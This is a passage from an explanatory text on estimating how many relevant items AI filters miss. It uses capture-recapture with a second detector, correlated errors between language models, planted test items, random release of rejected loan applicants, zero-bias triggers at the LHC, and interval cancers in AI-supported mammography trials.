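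## Estimating misses with a second detector or planted items

Because misses are rare in the excluded pool, most items in a random audit sample are irrelevant. Two other methods give more information per item read. An auditor can run a second detector over the whole collection and compare its finds with the filter's, or plant known relevant items in the filter's input and count how many get through. Unlike random sampling, these methods don't work for every kind of miss.

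### Capture-recapture

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by netting some, marking them and putting them back. If a tenth of the fish in a later catch carry marks, the marked fish probably make up about a tenth of the lake's fish. *Capture-recapture* works the same way with two detectors in place of two catches. If one detector finds n₁ relevant items, the other finds n₂, and m items are on both lists:

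estimated total = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

The filter in the example finds 950 relevant items. Suppose a second detector searches all 100,000 items and finds 900 relevant ones, 855 (95%) of which the filter had also found. If the filter caught the same share of all relevant items, there are 950 / 0.95 = 1,000 in total. The two detectors found 995 between them, so both missed five.

People have to check the items the second detector picks out, because false alarms inflate the estimate. If it picks out 1,800 items, only half of them relevant, and nobody removes the irrelevant ones, the formula gives 950 × 1,800 ÷ 855, or 2,000. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper about searching computer-checked proofs, shows that when one list is complete and correct, the estimate equals the true total divided by the share of the other list that is correct.

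When the lists are short, statisticians use Chapman's version of the formula, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) applies it to a sample of 2,000 betting markets. A keyword search flagged 49 of them, a search by meaning flagged 56, and 30 appeared in both lists. The estimated total is 91, with a 95% interval from 78 to 104, so the two searches together missed about 16. The paper does not rely on 91 as a count, because the estimate is too low when both searches tend to miss the same markets.

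### When both detectors miss the same items

The formula holds only if the second detector is as likely to find an item the filter missed as one it caught. If the two lists in the running example share 870 items instead of 855, the estimated total falls to 983. Together the detectors have found 980 items, so the auditor would conclude that both had missed about three, when the true number is 20.

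This happens if some items are hard for both detectors, even without a common-cause failure. The table splits the 1,000 relevant items into the familiar and unfamiliar kinds from the earlier example.

| Kind | Relevant | Filter found | Second detector found | Both found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 900 | 891 | 848 | 839 | 901 |
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 59 | 52 | 31 | 99 |
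| All | 1,000 | 950 | 900 | 870 | 983 |

The second detector finds about half of the unfamiliar items, whether or not the filter found them, so the estimate for unfamiliar items alone is nearly right. The combined estimate is wrong because most of the items the second detector finds are familiar ones, which the filter rarely misses. An auditor who can tell familiar items from unfamiliar ones can make a separate estimate for each and add them up. The total still leaves out items that neither the filter nor the second detector can recognize.

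If the second detector specializes in the filter's weak spots, the estimate is too high, because the two lists share fewer items than chance would produce. With these numbers, the lists must share at least 850 items, so the estimate can't exceed 1,006. An auditor would usually prefer an overestimate to an underestimate.

The overlap between two lists can't reveal which of these situations the auditor is in. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, ran into this while counting what AI agents had done from logs that lose records. In a live test, the two relays carrying the agents' logs went down together. An estimate from those two logs alone gave a 95% interval that contained the true count in only 10 of 277 runs. When Theodoro added a record of the state in which the agents had left their environment, the interval contained the true count in 269 of the 277.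 (Theodoro set aside another 23 runs. Counting them all as failures gives 269 of 300, or 90%.)

About 40% of the actions left no trace in the added record, because later actions had undone or overwritten them. But the record was still there when the relays went missing, which mattered more than its recall. In a separate simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that the end-state record couldn't show. The interval barely widened, but it then contained the true count only 19% of the time.

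A person who judges a random sample of the whole collection can serve as a second detector that is independent by design. Legal teams use such a sample, called a control set, which has to be very large when relevant items are rare.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

The cheapest second detector is usually another language model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks among the wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more errors than others. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies, which makes comparing the two best models less useful for finding misses.

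*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports an even higher figure of 87% on legal questions. These percentages don't carry over directly to a filter, because a decision to keep or drop an item has only one wrong answer. What matters for a filter is how often two models go wrong on the same item. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula, here in terms of misses:

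chance that both miss = b₁b₂ + ρ × √(b₁(1 − b₁) × b₂(1 − b₂))

The miss rates of the two detectors are b₁ and b₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is zero if the misses are unrelated. In the running example, b₁ is 5% and b₂ is 10%. A correlation of 0.23 raises the number of items that both detectors miss from 5 to 20.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false claims, reading the models' verdicts from their internal activity. Errors had an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. With the example's miss rates, those correlations would produce about 29 and 22 joint misses. Yet choosing a model from a different family did not reliably reduce shared errors. With one method of reading the verdicts, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With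 another method, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%. Shared errors depended more on how often each model was wrong than on how closely the two were related.

Correlations are higher on other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Those models are no longer current, but Kim and colleagues' result on accuracy gives little reason to expect newer models' errors to be more independent.

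Adding a third or a tenth model helps less than it might seem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model that used the correlation between each pair of language models predicted 2.3%. The observed rate is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems, but even the low end of its 95% interval (3.0% to 8.1%) is above the prediction. Chen also proves that correlations between pairs can't determine how often all the models fail together, so an auditor who has carefully measured each pair may still underestimate how many items they all miss.

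How a filter combines its models also affects how much it misses. In the Colombian study, a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, less than the best single model (90.5%), but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A filter can miss fewer items by passing on everything that at least one model marks to keep, instead of taking a vote. Reviewers then have more to check, because every model's false alarms get through as well.

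Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate résumés for particular jobs. They then simulated a market in which up to 20 employers each picked one of the models at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen applicants at random. Some of those rejections were surely right, because a weak applicant should do badly with every model. But an applicant whom one model underrates won't necessarily get a better rating from another.

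Developers can look for a better second detector without labeled data. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected 38 models' answers to the same open-ended prompts and measured how much space was saved by compressing two models' answers together instead of separately. Greater savings mean that the answers have more structure in common. Pairs with less in common also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Groups of five models chosen this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. That improvement is worth having if the method takes little effort, but the models' errors are still far from independent.

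### Cross-checking in five literature reviews

*Multi-AI Model Triage in Literature Reviews Concentrates Human Review*, by Witkowski, Martin and colleagues, tested cross-checking on a real filtering task. The team presented the results in November 2026 at a conference of ISPOR, a health economics society. Three models screened 26,778 records from five literature reviews. The system dropped records that all three models marked for exclusion, kept those that all three marked for inclusion, and left the rest for people to decide. The team compared the results with human decisions on the same records.

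In the two reviews with the most precise inclusion criteria, the models settled 57% to 62% of the records by themselves, recall was at least 99%, and nearly all the unanimous exclusions were right. Unanimous exclusions were much less reliable in a review of genetic tests for cancer, where people had included 38% of the records that all three models excluded. That review had many relevant records, and the models excluded few.

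The team also had a small model recheck everything that its main model, gpt-5-nano, had excluded. Where the two models made different mistakes, the recheck recovered 60% to 75% of the main model's misses. It raised recall from 96.3% to 98.9% in a review of treatments for chronic liver disease, and from 94.1% to 97.3% in the cancer review. The cancer figures work out to a recovery of about 54%, so the reported range may be a little high. Where the small model usually repeated the main model's mistakes, it recovered 5% to 26% of the misses.

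The low recoveries matter more because they would reassure someone who didn't have the human decisions. In the running example, imagine a second model that finds 855 of the filter's 950 items but only 5 of the 50 it missed. The auditor sees five new items in a pool of 90,000, and capture-recapture gives an estimated total of 956 and a recall of 99%. When a recheck finds almost nothing new, there may have been almost nothing left to find, or the second model may miss the same things as the filter.

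Witkowski and colleagues call gpt-5-nano a frontier model, but Chen's study lists it among the cheap ones. A small model might recover a smaller share of a stronger model's misses, since the stronger model would already have caught the easy items.

### Planted items

A tester can tell those two explanations apart by planting items whose relevance is known. Airports test baggage screeners this way. Software projects the image of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of an ordinary bag and records whether the screener stops the bag. A law firm can mix 300 documents it knows to be relevant into a collection, run the filter and count how many come through.

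If all 300 planted items get through the filter, the rule of three puts the miss rate for such documents at no more than 1%, so the filter's recall on them is at least 99%. In the running example, reading 300 dropped items without finding a miss showed only that recall was at least 51%. Planting gives a tighter bound because every planted item is relevant, so the tester doesn't have to search for rare relevant ones. A filter with a true recall of 95% would drop about 15 of the 300, giving an estimate of 95% and an interval from roughly 92% to 97%.

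Those 15 are also a direct test of a second detector. If it has 90% recall and its misses are unrelated to the filter's, it should find 13 or 14 of them. In the example where the lists had 870 items in common, the detector would find about nine.

These figures apply only to items like the planted ones, and known positives are items that somebody has already found. The filter in the running example misses all 40 relevant items that use an older vocabulary but finds 950 of the other 960. A tester who has only modern documents to plant would measure a recall of 99%, although the filter's true recall is 95%. A tester who planted copies of documents that the filter had already passed would measure 100%.

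A tester who thinks to plant some older documents will expose the problem, but the test gives only a miss rate for each kind of document, not the number of misses. A tester who plants 100 modern and 100 older documents might find that the filter passes 99 of the modern ones and none of the older ones. Overall recall is then 95% if 4% of the real relevant documents are old, but 59% if 40% are. The tester can't learn that share from the planted documents, so they also need to read a random sample of the real collection.

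Real errors are better to plant than invented ones, which may be too obvious or may differ from the rest of the collection in format or date. *"Not Used Elsewhere"* describes two software inspection experiments in which Briand and colleagues gave professionals four requirements documents containing 15 to 29 defects each. The defects were real mistakes that people had made while writing the documents or had caught later in development, and the researchers had put them back. The errors were therefore realistic, but someone had already noticed every one of them.

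If a filter passes on a fixed number of items, such as the top 10,000, each planted item that gets through takes the place of a real one. The tester should therefore run the test on a copy of the collection and use the original for the actual work.

### A costlier test for the riskiest cleared cases

When a better test is too expensive to use on everything the filter has cleared, evaluators can use it on the cases most likely to be misses. ScreenTrustMRI, a randomized trial at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, did this for breast cancer. Mammograms miss some tumors, particularly in very dense breasts. MRI finds more tumors and works equally well in dense breasts, but it is too expensive to offer to everyone.

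*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the trial chose its patients. An AI tool, which members of the team had developed, scored mammograms that radiologists had already cleared. The score combined the woman's underlying risk of cancer, the chance that her tissue was hiding a tumor, and any suspicious signs in the image. The tool rated 4,555 of 59,810 women (7.6%) as high-risk, according to the Swedish news report *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* (Gudmundsson, 2026). Of the high-risk women, 1,315 joined the trial, which randomly assigned them to an offer of MRI or to ordinary screening alone.

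Of the 663 women in the MRI group, 559 had the scan, and it led to a cancer diagnosis in 36 of them, or 64 per 1,000 scans. DENSE, an earlier Dutch trial, offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts and found 16.5 cancers per 1,000 scans. Judging by the MRI images, 31 of the 36 Stockholm women with cancer did not have extremely dense breasts, so the Dutch trial probably would not have offered them MRI. The Stockholm radiologists flagged 95 women for further tests, and 59 of them had no cancer diagnosis when the team reported.

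The trial's main results came out in the *Lancet* on November 30, 2026. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that the team counted the cancers it considered found too late over 27 months. These were cancers that surfaced between screenings, invasive tumors over 15 mm, and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes. The rate was 26.1 per 1,000 women without MRI and 4.8 per 1,000 with it, or roughly 17 women against 3 in a trial of this size. These counts are small, but chance would rarely produce so wide a gap.

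The comparison group makes it possible to estimate how many late diagnoses MRI prevented, which a count of recovered misses can't show. MRI led to 36 diagnoses but prevented only about 14 late ones. Some of the other cancers would probably have turned up in time at the next mammogram, and some might never have caused harm. Gudmundsson notes that the team needs longer follow-up to find out whether the scans save lives, and that regulators have not approved the tool for clinical use.

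MRI can find these tumors because it does not depend on whatever hid them from the mammogram, and the AI score raises the chance that there is a tumor to find. The revisit rule weighs both factors against cost. It also predicts that a further look will find less. This happened in DENSE, where the next round of MRI found only 5.8 cancers per 1,000 scans, according to *The paradox of MRI for breast cancer screening*.

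A targeted second look doesn't find misses among the cleared cases it skips. Gudmundsson reports just under 3 late detections per 1,000 women whom the tool rated low-risk. If that rate holds for all of the roughly 55,000 women the tool didn't flag, they would have about 160 late detections, compared with about 120 among the flagged women if nobody had MRI. Offering MRI to every flagged woman might prevent about a third of all late detections. The tool uses the same mammogram that the radiologists cleared, so it may well miss women whose images show no sign of a problem.

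An auditor of an AI filter can follow the same plan. For example, software could pick out the dropped documents whose scans converted badly to text, and people could read the original pages. If they found 64 relevant documents in every 1,000, they would have good reason to keep reading that group, but they couldn't use that rate to estimate the misses in the rest of the pool, because the software chose the group for being unusual. To estimate those misses, someone still has to judge a random sample of the remaining documents.

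## Letting some rejected cases through and following what happens

An audit sample works when a checker can tell from a dropped item whether the filter was wrong. A lawyer can do that with a contract, but nobody can tell from a rejected loan application whether the applicant would have repaid. Because of this selective-labels problem, the lender has to approve some of the people its filter would reject and see whether they repay. *Random release* means letting through a small, known share of the rejected items, chosen at random, and recording the outcomes.

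### How random release works

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications. Its model accepts 6,000, of whom 5,400 repay, and rejects 4,000. The lender then randomly approves one in 10 of the rejected applicants who scored just below the cut-off and one in 50 of those who scored far below it.

| Score | Rejected | Released | Repaid | Weight | Estimated number who would have repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
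| Just below the cut-off | 1,000 | 100 | 70 | 10 | 700 |
| Far below the cut-off | 3,000 | 60 | 24 | 50 | 1,200 |

The weight is one divided by the probability of release, so statisticians call the method *inverse-probability weighting*. A good applicant with a one-in-50 chance of release adds 50 to the total one time in 50 and nothing the rest of the time, which averages out to one. The estimate is therefore right on average, whatever the rejected applicants are like. Here the estimate is 1,900 people, so the model's estimated recall is 5,400 of 7,300, or 74%, with a 95% interval from about 70% to 78%. Without the weights, the lender would conclude from the 94 of 160 released applicants who repaid that 2,350 of the 4,000 would have done so. That is too high because the release favored applicants near the cut-off.

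The lender has to choose at random which rejected applicants to approve, and record each applicant's probability of being chosen. If loan officers pick the rejected applicants who look promising, the lender has the same problem as the doctors who decided which patients with normal scans should have a biopsy.

In this example, the experiment leaves the lender with 66 unpaid loans. Such an experiment is harder to justify when the harm falls on someone other than the operator. An email filter that releases one in 100 suspected attacks exposes the company's customers as well as its staff, and a court that frees defendants at random puts strangers at risk. The operator can exclude the most dangerous cases, but the estimate then doesn't cover them.

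Random release also requires a lot of reading when the items sought are rare. In the running example, releasing one in 100 of the 90,000 dropped items would give reviewers 900 more items to read, and 60% of the time none of the 50 misses would be among them. An audit sample of 900 would do no better, so the reasons to release items instead are practical. Reviewers judge the released items without knowing that the filter dropped them, the releases continue for as long as the filter runs, and any misses found can be added to the filter's training data.

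### Triggers at the Large Hadron Collider

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, use very severe filters. Bunches of protons cross inside its detectors 40 million times a second, too often to store every result, so a *trigger* selects which collisions to keep. At CMS, one of the two largest experiments, the first stage of the trigger has a few microseconds for each decision. Vami (2026) writes in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* that "an event rejected online can never be recovered."

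The experiments therefore record some crossings regardless of what happened in them. Physicists call these *zero-bias* data. A simple random sample would select every pair of bunches equally often, although some pairs collide more intensely than others. *The ATLAS Trigger System for LHC Run 3 and Trigger performance* (2024) describes how ATLAS, the other large experiment, accounts for this difference. When a collision deposits more than a set amount of energy, the zero-bias trigger records the same pair's next crossing, after the protons have gone once around the ring. Intense pairs set off the trigger more often, so they appear in the sample in the right proportion, but the selection doesn't depend on what happens in the recorded crossing.

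ATLAS *prescales* this trigger, keeping only a fixed fraction of qualifying events, about 10 a second. This is roughly one crossing in four million, so each recorded crossing represents about four million. A type of collision that happened once a second would appear in the sample about once every 46 days of continuous running. Zero-bias data are good for learning what ordinary collisions look like, but they contain almost none of the rare ones that physicists most want. For some purposes ATLAS instead uses *enhanced-bias* data, which contain more of the energetic collisions and include weights to correct for the excess.

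Physicists measure a trigger's efficiency, their word for recall, using collisions that they reconstructed carefully after recording. *Calorimeter-Based Triggers at the ATLAS Detector for Searches for Supersymmetry* (2012) gives the calculation for jets, which are narrow sprays of particles. The efficiency is the number of reconstructed jets that match a jet that fired the trigger, divided by the total number of reconstructed jets. If the trigger under test had chosen all the recorded collisions, the result would be misleadingly high, so physicists have to use collisions selected another way.

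One solution is to check a trigger against a second one that works differently. In *Performance of the ATLAS Trigger System in 2010* (2011), the team tested a trigger that detected particles hitting scintillator plates, using collisions selected by another trigger that looked for particle tracks. If 9,500 of 10,000 such collisions also set off the scintillator trigger, its efficiency for collisions of that kind is 95%. As in capture-recapture, the result is wrong if the two triggers tend to miss the same collisions, and the ATLAS team counted this possible correlation as a source of error.

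CMS also runs a software copy of its first-stage trigger and compares its results with the hardware's. *Performance of the CMS Level-1 trigger in proton-proton collisions* (2020) reports that these checks marked 1.36% of the 2018 data as bad, although faults in the trigger alone accounted for only 0.016%. Because the software copy follows the same rules as the hardware, the comparison can reveal a broken component but not a badly chosen rule.

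### Machine-learning triggers

A conventional trigger selects collisions with features that physicists have specified, such as a very energetic jet. CMS has added two machine-learning triggers, AXOL1TL and CICADA, to catch collisions that nobody thought to specify. Both learned from zero-bias data what ordinary collisions look like, and they give high scores to collisions that look different. Because zero-bias data don't depend on what earlier triggers kept, this training avoids the feedback loop in filters that learn only from the items they pass.

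The two triggers selected more than four billion collisions in 2024. Vami reports that the collisions no other trigger would have kept made up less than 1% of the first stage's output. *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (2024) describes running AXOL1TL at five thresholds, from very loose to very tight, and finds that the collisions it selects tend to differ from those the regular triggers select. CMS wanted that difference, but a trigger that picked collisions at random would also produce it. The pairs of muons, a type of particle, in the collisions AXOL1TL selected are better evidence. Two known particles, the J/ψ and the Z boson, stand out clearly in them, and the rarer, more energetic Z boson stands out more.

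Neither result measures recall. To measure it, CMS runs the trigger on simulated collisions that contain hypothetical new particles. According to Giacalone (2026), in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*, the fifth version of AXOL1TL catches more of most of these signals than the fourth at the same total rate. It also catches more than a conventional trigger that adds up the energy of the jets, while keeping fewer collisions. The simulated signals have the usual weakness of planted items, because they show how well AXOL1TL detects particles that theorists have already imagined, while the trigger's purpose is to find others.

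ATLAS is being more cautious with its version, GELATO, which it trained on enhanced-bias data from 2024. Giacalone reports that GELATO's first stage keeps one collision a second and its second stage keeps one every 10 seconds. The targets are 500 a second for the first stage and 10 a second for the second.

Wrong rejections do less harm in particle physics than in most uses of AI filters, because protons have no interests and a type of collision that the trigger drops today will happen again tomorrow. If zero-bias data reveal a fault, the team can correct the trigger and wait for more collisions, whereas an applicant whom a filter wrongly rejects may not apply again.

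### Loans to applicants below the cut-off

For decades, lenders have tried to avoid approving a random sample of the applicants they would normally reject. They usually use *reject inference* instead, which estimates whether rejected applicants would have repaid and adds those estimates to the data for the next scoring model. In the simplest version, a model trained on accepted applicants predicts these outcomes.

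The economists Kiefer and Larson (2004), in *Specification and Informational Issues in Credit Scoring*, object that assigning default rates to rejected applicants adds no information about defaults. Suppose a lender accepted 1,000 similar applicants, 10% of whom defaulted, and then assigns the same 10% rate to 1,000 rejected ones. The estimate is still 10%, but the lender now appears to have 2,000 observations because it has counted the same evidence twice, and the standard formula halves the estimate's variance. If the lender assigns the rejected applicants a higher rate instead, the new model will reproduce that assumption.

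Kiefer and Larson recommend experimenting with the scoring rule to find out whether a lender is refusing loans it should make. These experiments are feasible because the lender controls who gets a loan. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) also casts doubt on reject inference. When unrecorded factors influenced both the rejections and the defaults, the method depends entirely on expert judgment that the lender can't test.

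Compliance Action's *OCC Credit Scoring Study* (2005) describes large lenders that approved every applicant for a short period but set low credit limits for those they would normally have refused. A low limit caps the loss on each bad loan, though people may treat a small debt differently from a large one.

The most informative case is Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. It approved 1,967 applicants at random, and *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used the results to test reject inference. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of those Monedo had accepted in the usual way. The experiment therefore produced about 530 more bad loans than the same number of ordinary approvals would have.

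Monedo's scoring clearly worked to some extent, but these figures also imply that it rejected many good borrowers. The company had accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If both default rates apply to that period, 16% to 27% of the rejected applicants would have repaid, and the company's recall for good borrowers was between 36% and 72%. This is a rough calculation, because the data don't quite fit together. The study includes 39,579 accepted and 18,047 rejected applications, and even if every rejected applicant had defaulted, the overall default rate would have been 58%, not 66%. Either the data leave out many rejections or the random loans came from a riskier group of applicants.

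Kozodoi and colleagues compared nine ways of correcting a scoring model for the missing outcomes of rejected applicants. Only four ranked better overall than ignoring those applicants. The table shows what share of loans would be bad under three approaches if the lender accepted the best-scoring 20% to 40% of applicants.

| How the model treated rejected applicants | Bad loans among those accepted |
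|---|---|
| Ignored them | 23.9% |
| Assumed all of them would default | 31.4% |
| Used the best correction | 22.1% |

The team's own correction worked best, though the gain was small. It adds only those rejected applicants who are not too different from the accepted ones and whose outcomes a simple model predicts with confidence.

Statistical estimates worked much better for predicting how well a model would perform on all applicants. When a model was tested only on accepted applicants, the team's estimate of the AUC was typically off by 0.12. The team cut this error to 0.01 by using older risk scores as probabilities, drawing random outcomes for the rejected applicants many times and averaging the results. Kiefer and Larson's objection still applies, because the improvement came from the older scores and not from new information about defaults. The scores happened to be good enough at Monedo,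 and the team could show this only because it had the 1,967 random loans to compare them with.

A South African lender took fewer risks in its experiment and learned about fewer people. It randomly chose which of 787 applicants rejected under its normal rules to reconsider. The experiment left out anyone a loan officer considered egregiously uncreditworthy, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Small Consumer Loans for the Working Poor in South Africa*. J-PAL's *Small Individual Loans and Mental Health in South Africa* reports that the loans made money, although substantially less than loans to ordinary customers. This is good evidence that the lender's cut-off was too strict for people near it, but it provides no estimate for those the loan officers ruled out. Borrowers took risks too. Loans in this market cost about 200% a year, and J-PAL also reports an increase in perceived stress.

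### When a miss surfaces later

Doctors can learn about some of the cancers that screening misses without giving extra tests to people with normal results, because the disease may eventually cause symptoms. An *interval cancer* is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening. Countries that keep good cancer records can count these cases and use the counts to compare screening methods.

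The largest such comparison for AI is the Swedish MASAI trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Lancet*, January 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, AI scored each mammogram, used the score to assign it to one radiologist or two, and marked suspicious areas for them. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that this reduced the radiologists' reading by 44%.

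| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The team had decided in advance to count AI-supported screening as no worse than standard screening if the trial could rule out an increase in interval cancers of 20% or more. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported screening narrowly met that criterion. The 12% fall that Lund University emphasizes in its announcement could easily be chance, and the result is also compatible with an 18% rise.

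The difference in sensitivity is statistically clearer but harder to interpret. Judging by the percentages, screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. That is 76 more cancers found with AI, but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Counting the other 65 as avoided misses would exaggerate the benefit, as it would with the extra cancers that MRI found in Stockholm.

MASAI also doesn't show what happens when AI removes scans from human view. At least one radiologist looked at every mammogram, including those with the lowest scores, and could catch a cancer that the AI had scored too low.

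Interval cancers are an imperfect count of misses. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in only 37 (31%). The other 82 cancers were invisible on the mammogram or had not yet developed. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, which covers a newer, three-dimensional kind of mammogram, reviewers classed 8 of 46 interval cancers as clear misses, 19 as having shown faint signs and 19 as having shown nothing. Comparing two randomly assigned groups largely avoids this problem, because both should have similar numbers of cancers that no reader could have seen.

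### Scans that no radiologist reads

Evidence on true rule-out, in which the AI clears a scan by itself, comes mostly from old scans. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* used Norwegian records to calculate that if AI had cleared the 70% of scans with the lowest scores, it would have dismissed 1.8% of the cancers that screening had found. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe a Norwegian study of 30,724 three-dimensional scans, in which reducing human reading by a similar amount would have missed 2.7%.

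Those percentages cover only cancers that radiologists had found. In the larger study, the AI put 93% of these in its highest-scoring tenth of scans, but only 38% of the interval cancers. Its miss rate would almost certainly be higher than 1.8% if measured against all cancers, although radiologists had missed the interval cancers too.

A Spanish trial tested rule-out on new patients. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the trial screened 31,301 women between 2022 and 2024 using two strategies. In one, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, AI cleared the low-risk scans and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The second strategy cut the radiologists' work by 64% and raised the detection rate from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. It also raised the share of women called back for more tests from 4.8% to 5.5%.

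The trial applied both strategies to the same women, so radiologists read every woman's scan and could catch cancers on those the AI had cleared. This makes it a safe way to let rejected cases through. The higher detection rate is a net figure, so the AI may have cleared some scans with visible cancers while helping radiologists find a larger number in the scans they read. With three-dimensional scans, the detection rate stayed about the same. Cancers that both strategies missed would surface only later. The trial also can't show how many interval cancers would follow if nobody read the cleared scans, because the women whose cancers the radiologists caught were treated.

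Waiting for outcomes has other drawbacks. MASAI needed more than 100,000 women and two years of follow-up to collect 175 interval cancers, and its results describe software from 2021 and 2022. Some patients also leave before their outcomes are recorded. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* simulated rule-out using 114,229 mammograms from one institution, but had to exclude women without at least 12 months of further imaging there. If a woman went to a different hospital because of her cancer, her scan would not count as a miss. The AI might look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on which women left.

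### When no outcome comes back

Unlike an interval case in medical screening, a rejected job applicant who does well elsewhere will rarely come to the employer's notice, however long the employer waits. The applicant will also have done well in a different job with different colleagues.

An employer can get some idea of how many good applicants its filter rejects by interviewing a random sample of them, since a mistake at this stage takes up little more than an hour of two people's time. Suppose a filter rejects 4,500 of 5,000 applicants. The employer adds 50 of them, chosen at random, to the 500 who passed, and doesn't tell the interviewers which are which. If the interviewers want to hire one of the 50, the employer can estimate that the filter rejected 90 people they would have wanted to hire. That estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 2 to about 480, so the employer would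 have to combine the results of many rounds of hiring.

The estimate would also count applicants the interviewers liked, who are not necessarily those who would have done the job well. If the interviewers and the filter share a prejudice against people with gaps in their careers, interviewing more of these people won't reveal it. The employer could learn more by hiring some released applicants despite a poor interview, but few employers would be willing to do that. A vendor that reports recall for a hiring filter should therefore say whose judgment it used as the standard.

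## What people and models miss when they recheck rejected items

The audit calculations so far, including Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's exact bound, assume that the checker is always right. Real checkers overlook things, so audits have a miss rate too.

Suppose a checker recognizes only half of the relevant items they read. In the running example, 3,000 draws without a relevant item limit the number of dropped items that this checker would mark as relevant to about 90. Since the checker would mark only half of the relevant ones, the pool could hold 180. In general:

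adjusted upper bound = upper bound for a perfect checker ÷ the checker's sensitivity

| Checker's sensitivity | Upper bound on misses after 3,000 clean draws | Guaranteed recall | Clean draws needed for a bound of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90 | 91% | 3,000 |
| 90% | 100 | 90% | 3,300 |
| 70% | 128 | 88% | 4,300 |
| 50% | 180 | 84% | 6,000 |

Poor checking also makes an audit more likely to find no misses. If the pool holds 50 misses, a perfect checker who reviews 3,000 randomly drawn items will find none 18% of the time. A checker who recognizes half the misses they see will find none 43% of the time, and one who marks everything irrelevant without reading it will always find none.

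### Rare items are easier to miss

Only one in 1,800 items in the example's excluded pool is relevant, so a person reading 60 documents an hour would come across one about every 30 hours. Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which they call the *low-prevalence effect*.

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner varied how often a target appeared in a laboratory search task and showed that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The table below shows their results, as reported in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*.

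In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's 14 breast radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a single session. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed during normal work. Rarity may not explain the whole difference, because the six knew that the later session was an experiment, although people would presumably try harder when they thought the patients were real.

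The rarest targets come from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for contraband in simulated luggage X-rays. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes how Mitroff and Biggs used the game's data to compare 78 kinds of illegal item.

| Search | How often the target appeared | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory task | 50% | 7% |
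| | 10% | 16% |
| | 1% | 30% |
| Mammograms | 50% | 12% |
| | About 1% | 30% |
| Luggage game | More than 1% | 8% |
| | Less than 0.15% | 73% |

The prevalence in the last row is closest to that of the excluded pool, 0.056%. A checker who missed 73% of relevant items would raise the bound in the running example from 90 misses to about 333. But the players were not professionals, and the prevalence in that row is for each kind of item, not for contraband overall.

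### Why people miss them

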